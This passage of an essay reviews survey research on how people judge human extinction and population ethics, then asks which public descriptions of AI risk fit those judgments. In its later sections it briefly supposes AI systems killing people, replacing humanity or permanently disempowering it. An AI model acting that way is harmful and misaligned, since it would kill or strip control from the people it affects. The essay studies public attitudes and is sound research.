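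However, the two control groups gave very different answers. Both consisted of Americans recruited through Prolific, who used the same scale about two months apart. The January group leaned towards extinction prevention (+0.54) and the March group towards current issues (−0.68). That gap of 1.22 points is about twelve times as large as the difference the city question made, and far too large to be due to chance.

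The order of the questions could explain the difference. The January participants gave their priorities just after imagining a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, and only then estimated how likely extinction was. The March participants estimated the likelihood first, which may have reminded them that they didn't really expect extinction. Someone may also have reversed the scale by mistake in one of the studies. The data are public, so anyone could check this. If the order did matter that much, people's priorities are not fixed, and these two interventions were the wrong ones to change them.

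Neither intervention drew attention to the long-term future, unlike the reminder in the salience condition, which changed judgments of badness. An obvious next experiment would be to add that reminder before the ranking task.

Another possibility is that people doubt that anyone can do much about the risk. In the 2022 American sample, 92.4% said humanity could take actions that would reduce the risks "at least slightly", but that is a very low bar. When Coleman and colleagues asked participants in the training experiment whether society could "meaningfully" reduce the risk this century, 66.9% answered above the midpoint, and the average was a moderate 4.92 out of 7. In the 2024 survey, people thought governments could do the most (5.78) and typical citizens the least (3.04).

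Someone can believe all this and still think extra spending would be largely wasted, because the effect would be tiny or nobody knows which measures work. Others may think extinction is bound to happen eventually, so lowering the risk for a while makes little difference. The researchers did not ask about these beliefs in enough detail to know how common they are. It would help to ask people how much a given budget would reduce the risk, though their answers would be as unreliable as the other percentages.

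People may also feel that those who are suffering now have a stronger claim to help. Coleman and colleagues say they did not examine this rigorously, and they think other moral commitments that don't depend on consequences probably play a part too. The high ranks of healthcare and poverty fit this explanation. Car crashes fit it less well, because participants ranked them last even though they kill and injure people every day. Extinction would also kill everyone now alive, so concern for existing people doesn't by itself count against preventing it. The concern would have to be specifically for people whose suffering is certain and already happening.

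### Comparing extinction with other catastrophes

Coleman and colleagues compared extinction with issues such as healthcare and homelessness, but not with another catastrophe. Those issues are familiar, they affect people today, and nobody doubts that they exist. With so many differences, the comparison can't show why extinction ranks lower. People may care little about the end of humanity in particular, or they may give low priority to any disaster that will probably never happen.

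A better study would compare extinction with, for example, a pandemic that kills 10% of the world's population, with both equally likely and equally expensive to prevent. If people ranked both below healthcare, the low priority would have little to do with extinction itself. Researchers could then raise the pandemic's stated probability. Someone who counts only deaths should switch to preventing the pandemic once it is more than ten times as likely as extinction, while someone who also gives weight to the lost future should switch at a higher probability.

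A project at ORI, a research institute in Oregon, may provide some evidence on how much people think society should do to prevent extinction when that leaves less for other problems, such as meeting basic needs. ORI's *The End of the World* describes nationally representative surveys and experiments on this question. The researchers also plan to ask about unlikely hazards that would be less catastrophic. The US National Science Foundation is funding the work until April 2028.

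## Whether people count unlived future lives as a loss

People who choose the first difference in the three-outcome question may have forgotten about humanity's future, or they may have considered it and concluded that nobody loses anything by never being born. A reminder would be enough to change the minds of those who forgot, but the others would have to be persuaded that their moral view is wrong.

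In the 2019 experiments, reminding people of the future raised the share who sided with Parfit, so some people seem to forget it. But those who still chose the first difference after the reminder may not all believe that unlived lives count for nothing. Doubts about whether survivors would recover or whether the future would be good can lead to the same answer. To find out whether people count unlived lives at all, researchers have to ask about creating people without mentioning a catastrophe.

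### Whether one more happy person makes the world better

The intuition of neutrality, as philosophers call it, is that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. Many who find this appealing also think it is bad to create someone whose life would be miserable. Jeff McMahan, the philosopher who named this pair of views the Asymmetry in 1981, wrote that it fits common sense. For decades, apparently nobody tested this claim or Parfit's claim about most people.

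Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, asked 418 Americans about a happy couple with two children who are deciding whether to have a third. Participants judged whether certain facts were moral reasons for or against having the child. One fact was that the child would have an especially good and happy life, and another was that its life would be so full of suffering that it would not be worth living. About 74% thought both facts mattered. Only 14% thought the bad life mattered but the good one didn't, which is the answer that fits the Asymmetry.

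These participants judged both lives, which may have encouraged them to treat the two alike. In a further study, Spears told each of 426 other participants about only one possible life, rated on a scale from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible). His fitted lines imply that about 75% would count the worst life as a reason against having the child, but only about 53% would count the best life as a reason in favour. The wording may partly explain the lower figure, because the option "ethically irrelevant" now came with a note that the fact might still matter to the couple for other reasons.

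Some people may also have called the child's happiness irrelevant because they think parents should be free to decide. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, avoided this problem by leaving out the parents. They asked Americans to imagine a world of people whose lives were neither good nor bad, then to rate how much better or worse adding one person would make it. On their scale, 1 meant much worse, 4 equally good and 7 much better. The table gives the average ratings from two studies with a total of 526 participants.

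| World before the addition | After adding an extremely happy person | After adding an extremely unhappy person |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.64 | 2.38 |
| One million people | 5.06 | 3.08 |
| Ten billion people | 4.74 | 3.14 |

Participants judged that the happy person improved all three worlds about as much as the unhappy person made them worse. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the unhappy person to have the larger effect. In the second study, participants could say that the question made no sense or that they didn't know, but the researchers excluded only seven people from the analysis for doing so.

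Caviola and colleagues conclude that people do not regard the creation of new people as morally neutral. That is true of the average responses, but an anonymous economist who evaluated the paper for The Unjournal objected that an average of differing moral positions need not be anyone's actual view. Reinstein summarises this evaluation and a more favourable one by the ethicist Stijn Bruers in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical*.

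The published averages and standard deviations imply that at least 53% of participants thought the happy person improved the world of a million people. The other 47% could all have answered "equally good" if the 53% all chose 6. In the world of ten billion, which is closest to the real one, the minimum is only 32%. The true shares are probably higher, because these minimums assume that everyone who saw an improvement gave the same rating. The researchers have published their data, so anyone could count the exact shares.

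Strict neutrality therefore seems to be a minority view, though perhaps not a small minority. Between a fifth and a half of Spears's participants treated a very good life as no reason to create someone, depending on how he asked. So the moral-view reading could be true of many people who choose the first difference, but probably not of most.

### Whether billions more would be better still

By Bostrom's lower estimate, extinction would prevent 10^16 lives, but someone who welcomes one extra happy person may not welcome each further one as much. Caviola and colleagues asked 402 people which civilization they preferred in pairs where one was ten times as large as the other. All the civilizations were happy and would last for millions of years. Participants leaned towards 10,000 people over 1,000 (5.12 on a scale where 4 meant no preference) and only slightly towards ten million over one million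 (4.33). They preferred one billion to ten billion (3.71). The median participant's ideal size for a happy civilization was 1.5 million people.

On the total view, nine billion extra happy people at a time, for millions of years, would be an enormous gain, but these participants saw it as slightly worse than nothing. The researchers told participants that there would be no overcrowding or shortage of resources and excluded those who didn't accept this. Several of the remaining participants still wrote that they worried about crowding.

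Participants also cared about how happy people were on average. In another study, they strongly preferred 4,000 people at a happiness level of +60 to 6,000 people at +40, although total happiness is equal. Only about a third could work out the total when asked, but those who understood the arithmetic had the same preference.

This concern for the average could help explain why a description of a wonderful future changed more answers to the three-outcome question than a reminder did. Suppose a person judges human history by how good lives in it are on average. A future no better than the present wouldn't raise the average, however many people lived in it, so she would see little loss if it never happened. A far better future would raise the average a great deal. In the 2019 survey, people's expectations about the quality of the future were a much better predictor of their view of extinction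 than their view of adding a happy person was, as we would expect if many people think this way.

If the usual answer is an oversight, people should give more weight to the number of lives when they think carefully. Caviola and colleagues told some participants to follow their first reaction and others to think "long and hard" before choosing between civilizations. The table shows their average preference between 1,000 people at the maximum happiness of +100 and a larger, less happy civilization. Scores above 4 indicate a preference for the larger one.

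| Larger civilization | Its total happiness relative to the smaller one's | First reaction | After reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at +90 | 90 times | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at +70 | 70 times | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at +50 | 50 times | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| One million people at +50 | 500 times | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| One billion people at +50 | 500,000 times | 2.91 | 3.55 |

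Reflection raised the number in every row, so people seem to undercount lives when they answer quickly. Yet even after reflection, the average participant preferred 1,000 blissful people to a billion people whose lives were half as good. Spears also found limited signs that reflection matters. In one of his studies, asking about the bad life before the good one raised the share who counted both from 68% to 80%, mainly by changing the answers of people who did poorly on the Cognitive Reflection Test. He thinks seeing the bad life first prompts people to compare the two cases.

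People also want a population to be mostly happy before they consider it worth having. In another study by Caviola and colleagues, participants considered a world where happiness felt like falling in love and unhappiness felt like torture. On average, they said 76% of its people would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed. When the feelings were mild and exactly equal in strength, the average was 62%, although the most common answer was 51%. Bruers suspects that the wording of the question led participants to require a clear majority. If researchers asked how many people would have to be unhappy for a world to be bad overall, he argues, participants might require a clear majority there too.

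People seem to want a much higher ratio of happy to unhappy people when deciding whether to create a world than when judging whether a world is good. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites research in which people wanted, on average, roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one before they would push a button to create a new world. This figure calls for some caution, because the organisation gives priority to reducing suffering and a few extreme answers can raise an average a lot. But even much lower ratios matter for views on extinction. Someone who requires three happy people for each unhappy one, and expects the future to have only two, won't see the disappearance of that future as a loss.

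### Wanting humanity to continue

We can't infer how people judge extinction from how they judge additional lives. A person can want humanity to continue because she values its music, science or history, without caring whether a million or ten billion people carry them on. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans why extinction would be bad, lost progress was among the highest-rated reasons.

Caviola and colleagues asked people for the ideal size of a civilization in which everyone is unhappy. The median answer was 100, although zero seems the obvious choice. The researchers suggest that participants may value humanity's continued existence for its own sake. That is possible, but some participants may have assumed that a civilization must contain people. The instructions also didn't say whether other humans existed elsewhere. If they did, humanity would have continued without these 100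 unhappy people.

Wide support for protecting future generations also doesn't show whether people count unlived future lives as a loss, since someone can care about the people of the year 3000 without thinking it would be worse if nobody were alive then.

To test whether people value humanity's continuation apart from the extra lives it brings, researchers could hold the total number of lives constant. Suppose participants compared a humanity of ten billion people per generation that lasts 1,000 generations with one of ten million per generation that lasts a million generations. Both contain 10^13 lives. If all the lives were equally happy, someone who only counts lives would have no preference, while someone who values humanity's continuation would choose the longer history. In the study of happy civilizations, both options lasted equally long, so the preference for a billion people over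 ten billion isn't evidence that people would accept an early end.

### How philosophers explain why extinction is bad

Philosophers who deny that unlived lives are a loss usually still think extinction would be terrible. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, discuss two of them, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick. Both are contractualists, who roughly hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In T. M. Scanlon's version, each person may object only on her own behalf, so nobody may object that the universe would contain less happiness.

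Finneron-Burns argues that someone who never exists bears no burden and has no standpoint from which to object. She thinks extinction is wrong because of what it does to people who exist, such as killing them early. Anyone who reasons this way should choose the first difference, between no catastrophe and one that leaves survivors, as the greater one.

Frick agrees that we don't wrong people by failing to create them, but he argues that extinction is wrong because of what it means for humanity as a whole. His account fits people who want humanity to continue but don't care about its size. It can support either answer to the three-outcome question, depending on how much humanity's survival matters compared with the deaths.

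Frick supports neutrality with an example from the philosopher John Broome. People saved by a safer road will have descendants, whose total well-being will far exceed that of the people saved. Yet we ignore the descendants' well-being when we judge the value of road safety. Frick takes this as a sign that we think such lives don't count. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that we may ignore the descendants because we know so little about them. When a measure such as genetic screening aims to improve the lives of people not yet born, we do take their well-being into account. The same disagreement applies to the three-outcome question, since people who leave future lives out of a calculation may have decided that those lives don't count or may never have considered them.

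Beard and Kaczmarek's main reply draws on Parfit's last paper, published in 2017. Parfit argued that existing can be good for a person without being better for her than never existing, because if she never existed, there would be nobody for whom that was worse. An outcome without her is therefore less good for people in one respect. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that a contractualist could accept objections on behalf of people who would have had good lives. They point out that a miserable person can object to having been created, so existence can't be irrelevant to someone's interests just because she might never have existed.

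Beard and Kaczmarek don't claim that their argument would force Finneron-Burns or Frick to change their minds. In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns replied that Beard and Kaczmarek had assumed without support, in a related article, that coming into existence is a benefit and that this benefit matters. But their position is compatible with an answer that the surveys suggest is common, because they allow that the claims of existing people may take priority over this benefit. Someone who holds this view can say that adding a happy person improves the world and still find the first difference, between no catastrophe and one that leaves survivors, greater.

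In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) examines McMahan's attempt to justify the stronger belief that extinction would be the worst outcome that could realistically happen. McMahan starts from a case by Jonathan Glover in which everyone takes a pill that makes their lives as good as possible but leaves them infertile. The case resembles the sterilization condition, except that the living gain from it. McMahan thinks the pill makes things worse even though it is better for everyone alive, so he looks for the explanation in the people who could have had good lives. He argues that they matter for their own sakes and that existence would have benefited them.

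The pill doesn't prove this, because someone who follows Frick can also say that the pill makes things worse by ending humanity, without appealing to any individual who misses out.

Roberts has a different objection. She accepts that possible people matter and that a good life would benefit them, but says McMahan must also show that every loss counts against the outcome in which it happens. She thinks a loss may count only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. On this view, a miserable child's suffering makes her world worse, but when a happy child is never born, her loss doesn't make the world worse because she doesn't exist in it.

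McMahan objects that this reasoning gives the wrong answer when we could populate a distant planet where most people would have good lives but a smaller number would be miserable. If only the misery counts, we ought to leave the planet empty. The objection also applies to extinction, because any long human future is almost certain to include some miserable lives. Roberts replies that we may populate the planet, since each possible person has a much better chance of a good life than of a bad one. But she ranks the populated world below the empty one. Most people would probably find it hard to say that humanity's future is worse than an empty world. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, fewer than one person in ten called extinction good, although their answers also reflect the deaths it would involve.

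McMahan admits that his own view has an awkward consequence. If we have only a weak reason to create a happy person, the reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many people believe, but if we have a strong one, people have a duty to have children far more often than most would accept. He could say that weak reasons add up to a strong one over billions of lives, but people who prefer a civilization of one billion to one of ten billion don't seem to add them up that way.

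The table shows how these views would answer the three-outcome question if the survivors were certain to recover and have a long, good future.

| View | What makes extinction bad or wrong, apart from the harm to people who exist | Greater difference |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | The happiness of everyone who would have lived | Second |
| Parfit's appeal to achievement | Unfinished science, art and moral progress | Second |
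| McMahan | The good lives that possible people miss | Second, if the reasons add up |
| Beard and Kaczmarek | The same, perhaps with less weight than harm to existing people | Either |
| Frick | The end of humanity as a whole | Either |
| Finneron-Burns | Nothing that depends on unlived lives | First |
| Roberts | Nothing, if all else is equal | First |

Asking people about Glover's pill as well would help tell these views apart, because that case involves no early deaths, only the end of humanity and the unlived lives.

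### What a majority can show

McMahan claims that common sense approves of the Asymmetry, but in Spears's first studies only about one person in seven gave the answer that fits it. The claim may find more support in other settings. Bruers has only "weak confidence" that people reject neutrality and the Asymmetry, because he expects their answers to depend on which populations they can choose between. All the participants in these experiments were Americans recruited online. Reinstein looked for follow-up studies and found none.

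If a philosopher's conclusion is very different from what most people think, that may be a sign that one of the premises is wrong. *Zika, contraception and the non‐identity problem*, a paper that surveyed the public on a related puzzle, supports this use of public opinion by appealing to John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together.

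How much weight the public's judgments deserve is a moral question. Spears discusses the psychologist Joshua Greene's principle that we should distrust our automatic reactions to problems we have too little experience with. Nobody has experienced human extinction, so on this principle the answers people give after reflection should count for more, and those answers lean somewhat further towards counting every life. But many participants could not calculate a population's total happiness, and telling people to think hard does not replace letting them hear the arguments on both sides.

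Some of people's judgments about populations are very hard to defend. Caviola and colleagues found that participants thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers suffered less than the people already there and so raised average welfare. Few moral philosophers would accept this, no matter how many participants agreed with it. They would want to know the participants' reasons, and they should ask the same of the majority who find the first difference greater.

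## Which descriptions of AI risk fit these judgments

People who warn about AI describe different catastrophes. Some say it could kill everyone. Others say humanity would lose a long future or a wonderful one, and others that people might survive but never regain control of their world. These descriptions rely on different judgments about what makes an outcome bad, so a listener can find one alarming and not another.

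Schubert and colleagues did not mention AI in the texts they gave participants. But three of the texts are similar enough to these descriptions of AI risk that participants' responses suggest how many people share the judgments behind the descriptions.

| Description of an AI catastrophe | Closest condition | Public who judged extinction uniquely bad in that condition |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive could die | Control | About a fifth |
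| Humanity would lose its long future | Salience | 39–50% |
| Humanity would forfeit a very good future | Utopia | 67–77% |
| Humans would survive but permanently lose control | None | Unknown |

The last column doesn't show how many people would find a description alarming, because someone who agrees with the majority in the control condition can be as frightened of AI as anyone else.

### "Everyone dies"

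Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book about the danger of superhuman AI *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title refers only to deaths, much like the control text. This description fits the judgments of more people than any other, because even those who side with Parfit agree that eight billion deaths would be terrible. People can agree with that without having a view about unborn people or the next million years.

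The drawback is that deaths alone don't make extinction very different from other huge disasters. To someone who counts only deaths, a disaster that killed 99% of people would be 99% as bad as extinction.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, and a 10% chance that it helps someone start a pandemic that kills 80% of people, after which the survivors are sure to recover. The expected death toll is 640 million for the pandemic and 80 million for extinction. If society could remove only one of these risks, anyone who counts only deaths should remove the pandemic risk. To remove the extinction risk instead, a person would have to think that losing humanity's future is more than seven times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive.

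In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. The question doesn't mention survivors, so these answers may reflect which danger seems more likely rather than which would be worse.

### The word "extinction"

The best-known public statement on AI risk is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organisation, published in 2023. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it. In the wording that Kestin and Soares (2026) quote in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the signatories agree that lowering "the risk of extinction from AI" deserves priority worldwide, as do other dangers to whole societies, including nuclear war and pandemics.

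The statement gives no reason why extinction would be bad. It places extinction next to pandemics and nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors. A person who sees a greater difference between no catastrophe and one that leaves survivors than between that catastrophe and extinction could consistently sign it.

Kestin and Soares cite a YouGov poll from July 2023 in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed. The voters in the YouGov poll could agree simply because AI might kill a great many people, so their answers are consistent with the finding that only about a fifth of the public judge extinction uniquely bad.

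Kestin and Soares also put the statement to the audience at a Harvard event about the book in March 2026. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 93% agreed before the event and 96% after. We can't infer public opinion from these answers, because the respondents had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and Soares, who gave the talk, is also an author of the survey paper.

The word "extinction" may bring the future to mind more than "everyone dies" does. Schubert and colleagues didn't use it in the control text, but their salience and utopia texts both refer to humanity going extinct. The word could therefore have caused some of the change in people's answers, although the sentences about the future probably had a much larger effect. Until someone tests a version that adds only the word to the control text, the 2023 statement belongs somewhere between the control and salience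 conditions.

### What the stronger claim needs

Many people who work on existential risk go further and claim that extinction is uniquely bad. This claim depends on two assumptions beyond the number of deaths: that humanity would probably have a long and worthwhile future if anyone survived, and that losing that future would matter more than most of the deaths. In the experiments, a clear majority accepted the claim only after reading that this future would be wonderful.

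Someone who says "AI could cause extinction, which would be far worse than a disaster that killed most of us" should explain why it would be far worse. Most people don't start out with that judgment, and the premise about the future is the part of the explanation they are most likely to question.

Describing a very good future has the broadest support in the experiments, but it poses a problem in the case of AI because many people hope that AI will bring that future about. A person who becomes convinced that humanity could live without disease or poverty might decide to build advanced AI sooner. Specialists often hold this hope while also seeing a risk of disaster. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and found that 68.3% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly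 half of these optimists still saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

The American public is more pessimistic. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 53% said they expect AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% expect more good than harm. The question was about daily life, not the distant future, but people who expect AI to make their own lives worse may not readily picture it leading to a world without crime or sadness. A campaigner would have to persuade people that a wonderful future is likely, whereas the utopia text told participants to assume one.

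None of this shows that the public's first answer is correct or that it will last. Schubert and colleagues concluded that laypeople's views on how bad extinction is may be relatively unstable. They suggested that small changes in wording may have especially large effects because the questions are hard and most people haven't thought much about them. The stronger claim might fit more people's judgments after a public debate about humanity's future.

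A description can also fit what people believe without moving them. In a 1,063-person test of messages about AI, existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, and risks to jobs and children were the most effective.

### Surviving without control

The fourth description, permanent disempowerment, does not require anyone to die. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines it as the loss of meaningful human influence over civilization, with no realistic means of restoring it, and distinguishes it from a mere increase in automation. People might remain numerous and materially prosperous. The paper adds that calling this an existential catastrophe involves moral judgments about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

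None of the experimental conditions resembles human disempowerment by AI, because the survivors of near-extinction may recover and disempowered people can't. Schubert and colleagues chose to study extinction and leave out other existential risks.

The results for the other conditions are only weak evidence about disempowerment. When a catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them, most participants still found the first difference greater, so many of them may not see the loss of humanity's future as the main harm in disempowerment either. But living people would also lose their say over how they are governed, and perhaps their freedom, which could matter a great deal to someone who cares only about people alive today.

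The hardest comparison is between disempowerment and near-extinction. Someone who counts only deaths must prefer comfortable powerlessness to the deaths of 6.4 billion people, while someone who cares most about humanity's potential may have to prefer the deaths if the survivors would recover fully and losing control would ruin a long future. Probably few members of the public would share that second preference. On the total view, the answer depends on how happy everyone would be in each case, and self-government matters only if it affects their happiness.

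This makes one common survey phrase hard to interpret. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. A researcher who answered 5% might put extinction at 4% and disempowerment at 1%, or the other way round. If disempowerment killed nobody, the expected deaths would be 320 million in the first case and 80 million in the second. We can't tell from the published answers which case is closer to what researchers believe.

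The word "similarly" is presumably meant to exclude mild forms of disempowerment, but each respondent has to decide how severe is severe enough. Researchers might disagree, for example, about whether an outcome in which people are prosperous but have no influence qualifies.

People reporting the results also tend to give the disempowerment half of the phrase less prominence. Grace and colleagues present the answers under a heading about human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which criticizes the survey, describes the question as about extinction and mentions disempowerment in brackets.

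Mentioning control may also affect how likely the outcome seems. Grace and colleagues asked another group of researchers about the same outcome, but named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. The median estimate rose to 10%, and the average was 19.4% instead of 16.2%. Yet losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it shouldn't be more likely than all the ways together. Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so no one gave inconsistent answers. Perhaps mentioning control made a catastrophe easier to imagine.

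Public warnings about AI in 2026 mention both death and control. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that a researcher at the AI company Anthropic quit in September over concerns that AI could be on a path to wipe out humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of this within the next decade at more than 10%. Both warnings fit the "everyone dies" description of AI risk.

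Other warnings are about losing control of AI. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen on the "loss of human control". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down because AI could outpace people's ability to control it. But losing control can be the catastrophe itself or the event that leads to everyone's death. Listeners who aren't told which one a speaker means may picture anything from mass death to a comfortable life under machines.

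### What the 2026 polls measure

In a Public First poll for Politico in mid-September 2026, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "could destroy humanity one day", a phrase that news outlets interpreted differently. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* takes it to mean human extinction. Common Dreams paraphrases it as wiping out "human society", which could collapse while billions of people lived on. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's report on the poll, *Politico*, adds that the danger it refers to includes handing decisions to systems that people can't control.

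If journalists disagree about what the question means, the 2,100 people who answered it probably did too. Some may have been thinking of extinction, others of near-extinction or disempowerment, so we can't tell from the 63% how many people fear any one of these.

In a Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival." This question is closer to extinction, but a pandemic that killed 80% of people would also threaten human survival, and "concerned" combines how likely people think a danger is with how bad they think it would be. Other September polls are further from extinction because they asked about harms that a large cyberattack could cause. Reuters/Ipsos asked about serious harm to society, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* covers worries that AI models will act on their own to harm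 people.

None of these polls asked people to compare extinction with a catastrophe that leaves survivors, so even a 73% majority is not evidence that the public has come to share Parfit's view.

### Why AI could change the answers

Nobody seems to have asked the public the three-outcome question with AI as the cause, or asked people to compare extinction with disempowerment or replacement by AI. In their experiments on priorities, Coleman and colleagues mentioned advanced AI only as one example of an extinction risk, alongside nuclear war, an asteroid impact and an engineered pandemic.

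People who answer questions about extinction in general are probably picturing something other than AI. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years. They estimate that 58% of the public would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, and 9% AI. More people might name AI after the events of 2026, but the 2019 participants answered long before then.

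Naming AI as the cause of the catastrophe could change people's answers because they may expect something different to happen to the survivors. A virus may die out after a pandemic, but if a hostile AI killed 80% of people, the other 20% might still have to live with it. People who doubt that the survivors would recover are more likely to see the first difference, between no catastrophe and one with survivors, as the greater one. The share who judge extinction uniquely bad might therefore fall below a fifth, unless the researchers said that the survivors had shut the AI down.

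AI systems that replaced us might preserve our science and music and add to them, whereas in the utopia text all human knowledge and culture disappear with humanity. On the total view, a world full of happy machines might be no loss, provided that machines can be happy. Most of the minds in Bostrom's largest estimate of the possible future run on computers. Someone who wants humanity itself to continue would strongly disagree that nothing is lost, and the surveys so far don't show how many people hold that view.

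A useful study would ask people to rank several outcomes and then compare the differences between them. In one, an AI could kill 80% of people before the survivors shut it down and rebuild. In another, it could kill everyone and leave nothing behind. In a third, it could kill everyone and build a flourishing civilization of its own. In a fourth, it could leave everyone alive and comfortable but permanently powerless. If most people judged powerlessness to be much better than the deaths of 80%, the phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" would group extinction with an outcome that the public considers far less bad.
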